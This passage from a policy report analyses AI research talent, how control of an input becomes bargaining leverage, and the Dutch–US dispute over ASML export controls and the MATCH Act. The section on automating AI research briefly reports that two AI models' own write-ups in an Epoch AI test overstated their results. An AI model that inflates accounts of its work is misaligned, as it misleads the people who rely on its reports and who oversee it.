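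### DeepSeek's researchers

DeepSeek is the best-studied case of a frontier team trained largely in its home country. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 researchers listed as authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.

The share would be 65% if all 85 authors with missing records had spent their careers in China, and 41% if none had. These authors probably include many young researchers with few publications, who have had less time to go abroad, so the true share may well be higher than 53.5%.

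Only 31 researchers are named on all seven papers, and just ten of them have exclusively Chinese records. Foreign experience therefore seems more common at the core of the team than in the rest of it, although being named on every paper does not prove that a researcher made the main decisions.

Johnston and Zegart's 2025 study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 24% of DeepSeek contributors had ties to the United States, and that 63% of those had spent just one year there. In the update, 70.3% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had returned to China.

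Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has two problems: researchers leave after training there, and others train in China and never come. The 2026 data support both points, but the second matters more for leverage, because closing US universities to Chinese students today would not take away the training that DeepSeek's staff received in China.

### The bidding of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Meta recruited heavily for a new AI laboratory and reportedly offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. 宁 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly confirmed that Meta was making offers, and that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such sums cheap compared with the value at stake. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

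The table gives other reported figures. The American figures come from 钟's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (2026), and 钟 warns that some of them are inflated. The Chinese figures come from 智能涌现.

| Group | Reported pay |
|---|---|
| Highest-paid researchers in the United States | Up to $300 million over four years |
| Senior researchers at Google DeepMind | $500,000 to $2 million a year |
| A few people in each leading Chinese model team | Over 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year |
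| Another 10 to 20 people at each large Chinese company | Over 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year |
| Ordinary model researchers in China | 2 million to 3 million yuan ($280,000 to $420,000) a year |

ChinaTechNews puts the top Chinese pay packages at only 20 million yuan, so even the order of magnitude of the highest pay is uncertain. The pay gap between leading and ordinary researchers is clearer. 宁 attributes it to employers bidding according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person, and expects the premium to shrink if cloud companies run short of cash or some other input becomes scarcer.

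High pay did not guarantee that researchers stayed. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to a count that 宁 cites. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and its median researcher had been there for only 0.8 years, mostly because of this growth. When a staff of 100 becomes 250 within a year, at least 60% are new.

Anthropic has attracted people for reasons other than money. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to move to OpenAI, according to a recruitment-data firm that 钟 cites. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, announced in June that he was moving to Anthropic. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more recruits come for the money, according to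 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

Chinese companies can offer authority as well as pay. Recruiters tell researchers at OpenAI that they are one of several hundred there but could run a whole team in China. Tencent used this approach to hire Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. The company also hired about 30 of the nearly 70 specialists who left ByteDance's model team over the past year.

### Visas, travel limits and contracts

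Governments can influence where researchers live, but they have less power over this than over chips. The United States has tightened student visas for Chinese applicants since 2018 and now charges $100,000 for some new skilled-worker visas, which TIME suggested could harm innovation. ARI reports that Chinese state recruitment packages include signing bonuses above $400,000, plus housing.

Visa restrictions can protect particular secrets from a suspected spy, but they are likely to backfire as a way of denying China talent, because a researcher who cannot enter the United States may take their skills to a Chinese company. Restrictions on chip exports to China have a different effect, because Nvidia can sell those chips to American customers instead.

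A government has more control over people already inside its borders. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported the same year that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Such limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit these people but could discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home.

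Companies rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law, which can stop a researcher from taking files or disclosing specific information. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that these do not stop tacit expertise and general methods from spreading when people change jobs. 智能涌现 reports that some candidates describe their team's methods to a competitor as early as the job interview.

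A non-compete clause forbids a former employee to work for a rival for a set period. California refuses to enforce nearly all of these clauses, so researchers there can easily move between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese law allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain out of rival companies for up to a year. A particular training method can lose most of its value in a year, but a researcher's judgement stays useful for much longer.

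### Is research talent a chokepoint?

A lack of research skill holds developers back, but employers have trouble keeping that skill from rivals because their staff can leave. Zhou Chang, who had worked on pre-training at Alibaba, moved to ByteDance in 2024 and quickly helped it catch up in models that handle images and video, according to 智能涌现. Cheng Yean, a main contributor to Zhipu's models, joined Moonshot this year and worked on Kimi K3's programming skills, an area where Zhipu was strong.

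A company with money and chips can also replace researchers fairly quickly. ByteDance's founder spent eight months persuading Wu Yonghui, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, to lead its model team. That is a long time to recruit one person, but far shorter than the 18 years ASML took to get from an EUV prototype to commercial chip production. A country with no frontier developer would take longer because it would need to attract a whole team and provide a computing cluster for it.

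Rivals still try to deprive each other of key staff. An employee of one large Chinese company described a plan to approach a competitor's ten most important researchers and, if they refused to join, to help them found start-ups. ByteDance guards against losses by keeping two teams with similar abilities in its most important fields. By 钟's count, OpenAI has lost nine of its 11 founding members, but it still builds some of the world's best models.

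Ideas spread between developers even when researchers don't change jobs. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores on many tests, and published its method. Four months was therefore enough for a well-equipped rival to work out an approach that performed about as well. Rivals can adopt published designs with even less effort. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used much the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024.

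Epoch AI describes several ways knowledge can spread between AI companies, including gossip between researchers, job moves and reconstruction from public information. It also suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which companies put effort into something once they learn it is possible. Knowledge can spread in these ways even when developers keep their code secret, as they did with the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's 2025 data.

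Differences between finished models give a rougher measure of how long a lead lasts. In May 2023 the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. Fortune (2026) reported that the gap was 39 points by March 2026. On Arena's scale, these gaps imply that people would have preferred the American model's answer at least 85% of the time in 2023 and about 56% of the time in 2026.

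Arena measures ordinary users' preferences, which may miss differences on hard problems. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the frontier is probably a better guide to capability. Part of that lag comes from DeepSeek's shortage of compute, so its lag in research ideas may be shorter, unless distillation from other models is hiding some of it.

Outsiders can tell when an idea was discovered only if someone has published or copied it. A company may have methods that rivals still haven't discovered after several years, without anyone else knowing. But if there were many such secrets, the leading models should be pulling further ahead, and the Arena scores show their lead shrinking.

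### Whether AI can replace the researchers

Anthropic already uses its own models for much of its research. In an October 2026 stock-market filing, the company reported that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Based on ratings by its own models, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

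In a harder test, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

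These findings are compatible because most research time goes into writing code, running experiments and measuring results, and a model can lead many projects without having an important new idea. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results.

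Epoch AI's test covers only one method, so it cannot show how often models would succeed on others. Anthropic's figures do not show how much of the work that Claude led produced better models. Repeating Epoch AI's test with many methods invented after the models' training data ends would be more informative, as would training runs in which a model made the main design decisions.

For now, AI seems to be making research engineering much less scarce while leaving good judgement about what to try as rare as before. ARI notes that automation could reduce the need for junior engineers and make the rarest talent more valuable. Hiring in 2026 fits that prediction. In July, OpenAI reportedly recruited Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its research on self-improving AI.

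Making engineering easier also increases the demand for compute, since a researcher who can have 45 times as much code written needs more chips to test it all. If models do learn to invent training methods, companies will also find it easier to withhold research skill, because they can keep a model on their own servers but cannot stop a researcher from resigning.

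## What turns control of an input into bargaining power

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by being able to withhold something from it. Akimitsu argues that concentration can be converted into leverage, because whoever controls an input that nobody else can supply also controls the output that requires it. That conclusion needs at least five premises:

1. The input is essential to something the target wants.
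2. The target cannot replace it before the dispute ends.
3. The holder can actually withhold it.
4. Withholding it would hurt the target more than the holder.
5. The holder can bear the target's retaliation.

An input that meets the first three is a chokepoint. The premises about replacement, relative harm and retaliation resemble the conditions that Dylan thinks a middle-sized country must meet to influence a great power.

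### Outside options

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide the gains from cooperating. If V is the total value of a deal, and d₁ and d₂ are the outside options of the holder and the target, then:

holder's payoff = d₁ + ½ × (V − d₁ − d₂)

Each side of a deal receives its outside option plus half of the value the deal adds. This equal split assumes that neither side is more patient or a better negotiator.

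Suppose a machine maker and a chipmaker can earn $100 million together. Without a deal, the machine maker would earn $20 million from another customer and the chipmaker would earn $40 million with older machines. The deal therefore adds $40 million, and if they split that gain equally, the machine maker gets $40 million and the chipmaker $60 million. If the chipmaker loses access to the older machines and would earn only $10 million without a deal, the machine maker's payoff rises to $55 million, even though its own machines have not improved.

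If the machine maker then loses its other customer and would have to pay for an idle factory, its outside option might fall by the same $30 million, to −$10 million. The payoffs go back to $40 million and $60 million. The split depends only on the difference between the outside options, so lowering both by the same amount doesn't change it.

Governments often want something other than money, such as a vote at the United Nations or limits on trade with a rival. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, measure power over a target by the largest loss it would accept to keep its supply, which is the difference between how well off it is with the supply and how well off it would be after a cutoff. If the chipmaker has no older machines to use instead, it earns $45 million with the original deal and $10 million without it, so it would accept a demand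 that cost it up to $35 million.

### Whether the target can do without the input

In Clayton and colleagues' model, the damage from a cutoff depends on the share of the target's spending that goes on the lost inputs, Ω, and on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Leaving aside diminishing returns, the target keeps this fraction of its output:

(1 − Ω)^(1/(σ − 1))

The table shows how much output it loses.

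| Share of spending cut off | σ = 5 | σ = 2 | σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 16% | 50% | 97% |

If σ is 1 or less, the loss is total. The model uses one σ for everything a country buys, but how easily buyers can find substitutes can differ greatly even between one company's products. Mertens, a researcher at Princeton University, notes that existing theories do not explain why one of a company's products can be a powerful chokepoint when others are not. For example, ASML's customers can buy some immersion machines from Nikon, but they can buy EUV machines only from ASML.

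Even if an industry can't work without an input, its government may let the industry suffer rather than make concessions. This is the most serious objection to the premise that the input is essential. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, points out that American financial sanctions did not win concessions from Iran or Venezuela. A government might likewise accept worse AI models for years rather than give up a territorial claim.

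The premise about replacement has a different problem, because targets can prepare before anyone threatens them. In the 1970s the bank now called Citibank developed a private system for sending payment messages. Other banks feared becoming dependent on it, so they built their own, SWIFT (Farrell and Newman, 2019, *Weaponised interdependence*). By 2016 about 11,000 financial institutions used SWIFT and governments had begun to use it for sanctions, so the banks had avoided one chokepoint by creating another. In late 2024 Chinese companies prepared more simply, by stockpiling high-bandwidth memory just before US controls took effect.

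### Whether the holder can withhold it

Farrell and Newman call using such dependence to coerce others "weaponized interdependence". They argue that trade and communication tend to concentrate in a few hubs, and that the states controlling these hubs gain two kinds of power. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off from the hubs. The "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch everyone, is the ability to collect information from whatever passes through them.

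To gain bargaining power from a hub, a state needs legal authority over it and institutions able to use that authority. The United States could collect large amounts of foreign internet traffic because so much of it passed through American companies, but it had no laws that let it order those companies to cut other countries off. By contrast, US export law can stop sales of AI chips across much of the world, but officials have trouble finding out where the chips are and who rents them.

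The main objection to this premise is that "the holder" is often several parties with different interests. A company owns the input and wants to sell it, while the government that wants to withhold it may need other governments to withhold it too. The European Union could act against users of SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously. Clayton and colleagues note that sanctions on Russian oil and gas did less damage than they could have because China and India kept buying.

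The four AI inputs differ most in how easily their holders can withhold them. A government can stop most deliveries of lithography machines and large shipments of accelerators, but copied data and researchers who resign are much harder to withhold. Data and research skill can therefore give their current holder much less leverage than chips, even when a good model needs them just as much.

Hubs such as SWIFT also keep their position partly because a payment system is more useful when other banks are on it. ASML's monopoly comes more from tacit knowledge and years of spending. That may make it more durable, since Drezner expects technologies that require huge fixed investments to be harder to displace. But a single working rival would hurt ASML more than it would hurt SWIFT, because a chipmaker can switch machines without waiting for every other chipmaker to switch.

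### Who loses more

Nazi Germany's economic pressure on its neighbours prompted the economist Albert Hirschman to write the classic account of unequal dependence, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, describes Hirschman's "influence effect" as the power a dominant state gets by arranging its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large one, which gets 2% of its imports from the small country. If trade stops, the small country has to find new buyers for half its exports, while the large one has to replace only 2% of its imports. Hirschman returned critically to the book in a 1978 essay, *Beyond asymmetry*.

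Hirschman also devised what is now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for this book, to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Regulators later adopted it to measure concentration in markets. In its original use, a high score suggested that the buyer or seller was vulnerable. That vulnerability is closer to leverage than a supplier's market share is.

Economists have recently tested his ideas with trade data. Ernest Liu of Princeton and his co-author Yang found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than expected for the size of its economy, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). Their result covers trade as a whole and could differ for AI inputs, where the United States is much stronger.

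The holder can have bargaining power even if it would lose more from a cutoff than the target would. Suppose a cutoff would cost the holder $10 billion and the target $5 billion, and the holder demands something that would cost the target $1 billion. The target should give in if it is sure that the holder would go through with the cutoff. Relative harm matters mainly because it affects how likely the holder is to follow through, and because a target that can hurt the holder badly can bargain over the demand.

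### Retaliation and combined threats

A target can retaliate through trade unrelated to the input. This makes the premise about retaliation hard to test, because an analyst can explain almost any failed threat afterwards by citing a countermeasure the holder might have feared. A fair test would list in advance what each side could cut off and estimate the cost of each cutoff.

Controlling several inputs helps a country threaten others and withstand retaliation. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces the power of countries like the United States and China to "joint threats", in which disobedience in one area brings punishment in many. Suppose losing advanced chips would do a country 6 units of harm and losing access to dollar payments would do another 8. Neither threat alone would make it accept a demand that did 10 units of harm, but the two together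 would.

Joint threats can also create value for the target. Under China's Belt and Road Initiative, a borrower that defaults on a Chinese loan also risks losing Chinese construction and trade. That makes default less attractive, so the borrower can borrow more, and China can ask for political concessions in return. According to *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026), the United States combined inducements in a similar way in May 2025, when it offered Gulf governments Nvidia chips along with security guarantees and investment deals.

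Compliance is still voluntary in Clayton and colleagues' model, so a demand will fail if meeting it would hurt the target more than losing everything the holder can take away. The holder's own exporters and banks also bear more of the cost as the threat gets broader. A country with one very strong input, such as the Netherlands, has much less to combine into a threat.

### How several suppliers share the gains

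Nash's rule covers two parties, but making an accelerator takes many. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, extends the idea to larger groups. Each party is credited with the value it adds when it joins the project, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join.

If a chip designer, a foundry and a memory maker can together make a product worth 1, but no two of them can make anything without the third, then whoever joins last adds the full value. The three can join in six possible orders, and each comes last in two of them, so each adds a third of the value on average and gets that share.

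With a second memory maker that could fill the whole order, the four firms can join in 24 different sequences. The original memory maker adds value only when it joins after the designer and the foundry but before its rival, which happens in two of the 24. It and its rival therefore each get a share of 1/12, and the designer and the foundry split the remaining 10/12 equally.

| Party | One memory maker | Two, each able to fill the order | Two, each able to fill half |
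|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Foundry | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Original memory maker | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| New memory maker | – | 1/12 | 1/6 |

A second source therefore cuts the original supplier's share by three quarters. But the designer gets only half of what the memory makers lose, and the foundry gets the other half without doing anything. So a buyer has less reason to pay for a second source if it still depends on another supplier that has no competitor.

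The last column shows why the second source needs spare capacity. If each memory maker can fill only half the order, the designer needs both, and together they get the same one-third share as a monopolist would. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory were in much this position in 2026. All of them had effectively sold out, so having three suppliers gave customers little protection.

Indispensable parties in the same supply chain also have to share the gains. If there are three, each gets a third, and if there are ten, each gets a tenth. ASML, for example, has to share with Zeiss, Trumpf and the companies that supply memory and packaging. A government whose licence the seller needs is in effect another indispensable party.

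These fractions are averages, not forecasts for any particular supplier. Two memory makers competing hard on price might end up with almost nothing, while a supplier with a long contract could keep a large share for years after a rival appeared.

### Leverage, profit and the power to make rules

Clayton and colleagues warn that neither a high profit margin nor a concentration index measures power. A supplier can use its leverage to charge a high price, but that leaves less leverage for other demands. In the earlier example, the machine maker could raise its price until the chipmaker earned only $10 million from the deal. The chipmaker would then have nothing to lose by walking away, so the machine maker could not also make it stop selling to a rival. A government that wants political concessions may therefore prefer its companies to charge moderate prices.

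Profit and leverage can also belong to different parties. Nvidia earns the money from its chips, but the US government decides whether to license their sale to China.

Leverage also differs from what the political economist Susan Strange called structural power, "the power to decide how things shall be done", in the definition Dylan quotes. A country with leverage has to make a demand and be ready to act on it, whereas one with structural power sets rules that others routinely follow. Ereli lists Strange's four areas of structural power (security, production, finance and knowledge) and argues that compute is now a fifth, on which the other four increasingly depend.

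That overstates the role of compute, since most banking and manufacturing does not depend on frontier AI. But the foreign direct product rule fits Strange's idea well, because it binds foreign companies that make things the United States cannot. The rule works only while those companies need American technology, so this structural power also rests on leverage. Some US officials feared that using the rule would lead allies to redesign their products without American parts.

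### Threats that nobody carries out

A threat can succeed without interrupting any trade. During the Suez crisis, the United States threatened to sell sterling and block emergency loans while the pound was under pressure, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal. A former US official told Dylan that the foreign direct product rule was a "pistol on the table" in talks with the Netherlands.

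The target has to believe the threat. If it would lose L from a cutoff and c from meeting the demand, and thinks the chance of a cutoff is p, it should give in only when p × L is greater than c. If L is 50 and c is 20, the chance has to be above 40%. The target may think a cutoff is less likely than that if it would also badly hurt the holder of the input. Clayton and colleagues suggest that the threat can still be believed if the holder deals with many countries, because backing down once would encourage the others to resist.

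The target also has to believe that giving in will restore its supply. If the holder would keep the restrictions anyway, the target gains nothing by complying. An export control meant to keep a rival permanently behind may therefore succeed without giving the holder any bargaining power. Drezner describes a related paradox in which states are most eager to sanction the countries least likely to yield. Those countries resist because they expect further conflict and do not want to look weak or strengthen an opponent.

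Successful threats are easy to miss because the target may change its policy before anyone announces a sanction. Counting only the sanctions that governments imposed would therefore overrepresent failed threats. But the absence of a cutoff is not itself evidence of leverage, so researchers need records or interviews that show whether the target's officials worried about losing the input and changed their decision because of it.

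Carrying out a threat can make the next one more believable, but it also gives every dependent country a reason to find another supplier. Farrell and Newman report that China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers after the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and they warn that allies could also leave networks they see as abused. Drezner argues that the ability to weaponize interdependence makes coercion attempts more common but no more likely to succeed. China's 2010 cutoff of rare earths to Japan seemed to work, but it weakened China's hold on the market in the long run.

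Finding another supplier is expensive, which slows the erosion of a supplier's bargaining power. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, argue that the specialisation and scale that make trade profitable also make the alternatives worse. A country that wants more security has to give up some of the gains from trade. Promises of extra benefits, such as aid, give targets less reason to leave than threats do, because a target that refuses them is no worse off than before.

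### When the scarcity will end

Few of these inputs will stay scarce forever, and how long the scarcity is expected to last affects when the holder should use its leverage. Suppose the holder can win concessions worth 10 a year for as long as the target depends on the input. The target will have a substitute in ten years if left alone, but in six if the holder makes its demand, because the demand will prompt a crash programme.

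Acting today would yield 60. Acting in four years would also yield 60, because six years of dependence would remain, and the holder could sell normally in the meantime. Each further year of delay would reduce the yield by 10. But if the target has already started the crash programme, every year of delay reduces the yield by 10, starting with the first.

China is closer to the second case because it has been working on its own EUV machines for years. Holding back to avoid provoking it would therefore save less time than it might have before 2019. A government that expects Chinese EUV machines in volume by 2030 has a much stronger reason to act now than one that expects them around 2040. But if it acts on the earlier date and that date is wrong, it could give up valuable trade for nothing.

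The target has a reason to stall, because its outside option improves as its own technology does. It also can't easily make believable promises about what it will do once it no longer needs the input. The holder should therefore prefer concessions that the target must deliver immediately or would find hard to reverse.

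## How much leverage the Netherlands and Taiwan have over the United States

The Netherlands and Taiwan each host a company that American AI developers cannot yet do without. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the logic dies for nearly all leading accelerators. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argued in a law journal that ASML gives Europe "great leverage" in the contest over chips. Dylan, who interviewed former officials about ASML in 2026, concluded that the company gives the Netherlands little leverage on its own.

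### How the Dutch came to restrict immersion machines

After the United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, it wanted the Dutch to stop selling their best immersion DUV machines to China. President Joe Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month.

Both governments classified the machines by overlay error (misalignment between layers), because machines with a smaller error are better suited to repeated exposure.

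| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Required licences for 11 types of American equipment used to make advanced chips |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Required licences for machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nm or less (NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) |
| October 2023 | United States | Required licences for Dutch machines with an error above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm (including the NXT:1970i and 1980i) if they were for advanced chips |
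| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revoked licences to ship the NXT:2050i and 2100i to China |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Required its own licences for the machines in the American rule of October 2023 |
| December 2024 | United States | Extended the foreign direct product rule to re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

The October 2023 rule was the most aggressive of these steps. US export law normally covers a foreign-made product only if American content makes up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. For these machines the United States lowered the threshold to zero, so a single American part brought a machine under US control. The rule stopped applying eleven months later, when the Dutch government regained control of the licences by adopting the same restriction, as Washington wanted.

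### What the officials said

Dylan, a Harvard scholar who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, spoke to senior former US and Dutch officials involved in the negotiations. The study treats ASML as a "most likely" case, meaning that if control of a chokepoint ever produces leverage, it should do so here. If ASML gave the Dutch little influence, countries with weaker chokepoints should expect even less.

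Some evidence suggests that the Dutch influenced Washington. The October 2022 rules put American toolmakers, especially Lam Research, at a disadvantage before the Dutch had agreed to anything. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, said at the time that allies had wanted the United States to have "skin in the game". One former official described the rules to Dylan as a bet on getting the Dutch to agree fairly quickly. The rules also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV.

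The Dutch also gained time for ASML by issuing licences in September 2023 that let it keep shipping restricted machines to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

Dylan found other explanations for most of this. The US government would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. The US and Dutch governments had also agreed the timetable for the Dutch controls in advance. When US officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch soon revoked the licences. ASML made money from the delay, but the sales it made before US officials noticed did not change any American decision.

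The Dutch government had good reason not to restrict sales to China, which accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion lithography sales in 2024. A former US official told Dylan, referring to the restrictions, that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

The United States could have applied the foreign direct product rule to ASML from the start. Officials said it waited mainly because the Biden administration was committed to its alliances. No former US official mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation, and several thought they should have pushed harder or sooner.

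### The American parts in ASML's machines

The Dutch government could legally stop ASML's exports, but the United States could then stop ASML from making its machines. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary develops electron-beam inspection machines in San Jose. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and the machines contain chips that American companies designed with American software.

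ORF Middle East, a think tank, calls this position a "regulatory veto" over Dutch exports. If the Dutch stopped delivering EUV machines and the United States responded by blocking the light sources, American chip designers would eventually suffer badly, but ASML would lose its most important product immediately. Dylan describes the likely result as mutually assured destruction "at best", because the United States could also use its power over finance or Dutch security.

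A Dutch cutoff would also be hard to confine to the United States. Many of the EUV machines that make chips for American companies are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Netherlands would have to stop supplying those countries too. Machines already installed would keep running for some time, which would give the US government time to respond.

### How far to trust the interviews

The officials were describing decisions they had helped make up to four years earlier. People in that position may prefer to remember being generous to an ally rather than afraid of one. Dylan does not give the number of interviewees in the study, which is a preview of a longer paper. If the group was small, one or two people with different memories could have changed the finding that nobody mentioned retaliation.

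The officials' two possible motives are also hard to separate. The Biden administration saw allies as multiplying American strength, and ASML was part of what the Netherlands contributed. The Dutch think tank Clingendael argued in Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* that the American rules would not work without ASML. An official who talked about voluntary cooperation may therefore have been thinking partly of ASML.

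That would still be weaker leverage than claims about chokepoints usually imply. If the Netherlands withheld its cooperation, Washington could use the foreign direct product rule instead. Dutch consent was valuable only to the extent that it spared the United States the harm of using the rule, mainly damaged alliances and foreign companies switching away from American parts.

Government documents from 2022 and 2023 would be better evidence than recollections. An American assessment that recommended waiting because of the risk of a Dutch cutoff would contradict Dylan's conclusion. Comparing how the same officials treated an ally that had no chokepoint would also help.

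The finding may also not apply to other presidents. If respect for alliances restrained Washington, a less patient government would probably put more pressure on the Dutch, and the pressure did increase in 2026.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in Congress on 2 April 2026. The sponsors want to keep China from buying "chokepoint" equipment it cannot build itself, according to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026).

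The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill singles out the Chinese companies CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, according to MeriTalk. A March draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *MATCH Act*) asked allies to adopt a policy of refusing licences for both exports and servicing to designated Chinese facilities.

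The servicing ban could matter more than the ban on new sales. Chinese factories have more than 300 ASML machines, and CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Without ASML's maintenance, yields in those factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* that servicing by American and allied companies is also speeding up China's work on its own immersion machines. But IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports the criticism that Chinese engineers who can no longer get repairs will take the machines apart and copy them.

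Estimates of how much ASML would lose vary widely. IO+ estimates that $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue is at stake and puts total Chinese sales at up to $9 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15%, or almost €5 billion at the 2025 level. That is much more than the usual figure for servicing, so his estimate presumably includes lost machine sales in China. ASML could recover some of the loss because customers elsewhere already want more machines than it can make.

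Defying Washington's rules would be risky for ASML. Suppose compliance would cost the company 15% of its revenue, and losing American parts would cost it all of its revenue. Compliance would then be cheaper if ASML thought the chance of losing the parts was above 15%. ASML could not redesign its machines to work without American parts within 150 days, whereas Washington could enforce its rules almost immediately.

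China has also made it riskier for companies to comply with American restrictions. According to IO+, Beijing issued decrees this year under which foreign companies could face severe punishment for breaking a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore be punished in China for following American rules.

### The alleged EUV machine in China

In meetings with ASML executives in June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington believed that an EUV machine might be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one.

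The US government has published no evidence. Anonymous officials told Bloomberg that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment, but they would not provide proof. ASML also denies this claim. It says it can account for every installed machine through remote monitoring, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*.

The claim that a complete EUV machine is running in China seems unlikely to be true. The machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so a buyer would have to move it secretly and then keep it working without ASML. Smuggled components are more plausible, since the Shenzhen team used parts from old ASML machines in its prototype. Still, the accusation left ASML having to prove that no machine was running in China, while the Dutch government was trying to persuade Congress not to pass the MATCH Act.

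### Does open resistance change the conclusion?

Dutch ministers have opposed the bill more and more openly. They had made at least two trips to Washington by late June. In November the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond US borders "unacceptable between partners". Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

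Sjoerdsma also said that if the bill passed, the government would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the European Union to limit the damage, including by considering countermeasures. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes this account to Reuters. In early December, the Dutch parliament and then the cabinet decided to write to Congress. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise and said that several European countries were willing to act together, according to *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (Nieuws.nl, 2026).

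None of these reported statements includes a threat to withhold ASML's machines from American companies or their suppliers. The Dutch are trying to make the bill politically harder to pass by lobbying Congress and gathering European support. The EU could use the size of its market in any countermeasures, which would make them a more believable threat than a Dutch cutoff of EUV machines. That fits Dylan's view that a chokepoint needs other kinds of power behind it.

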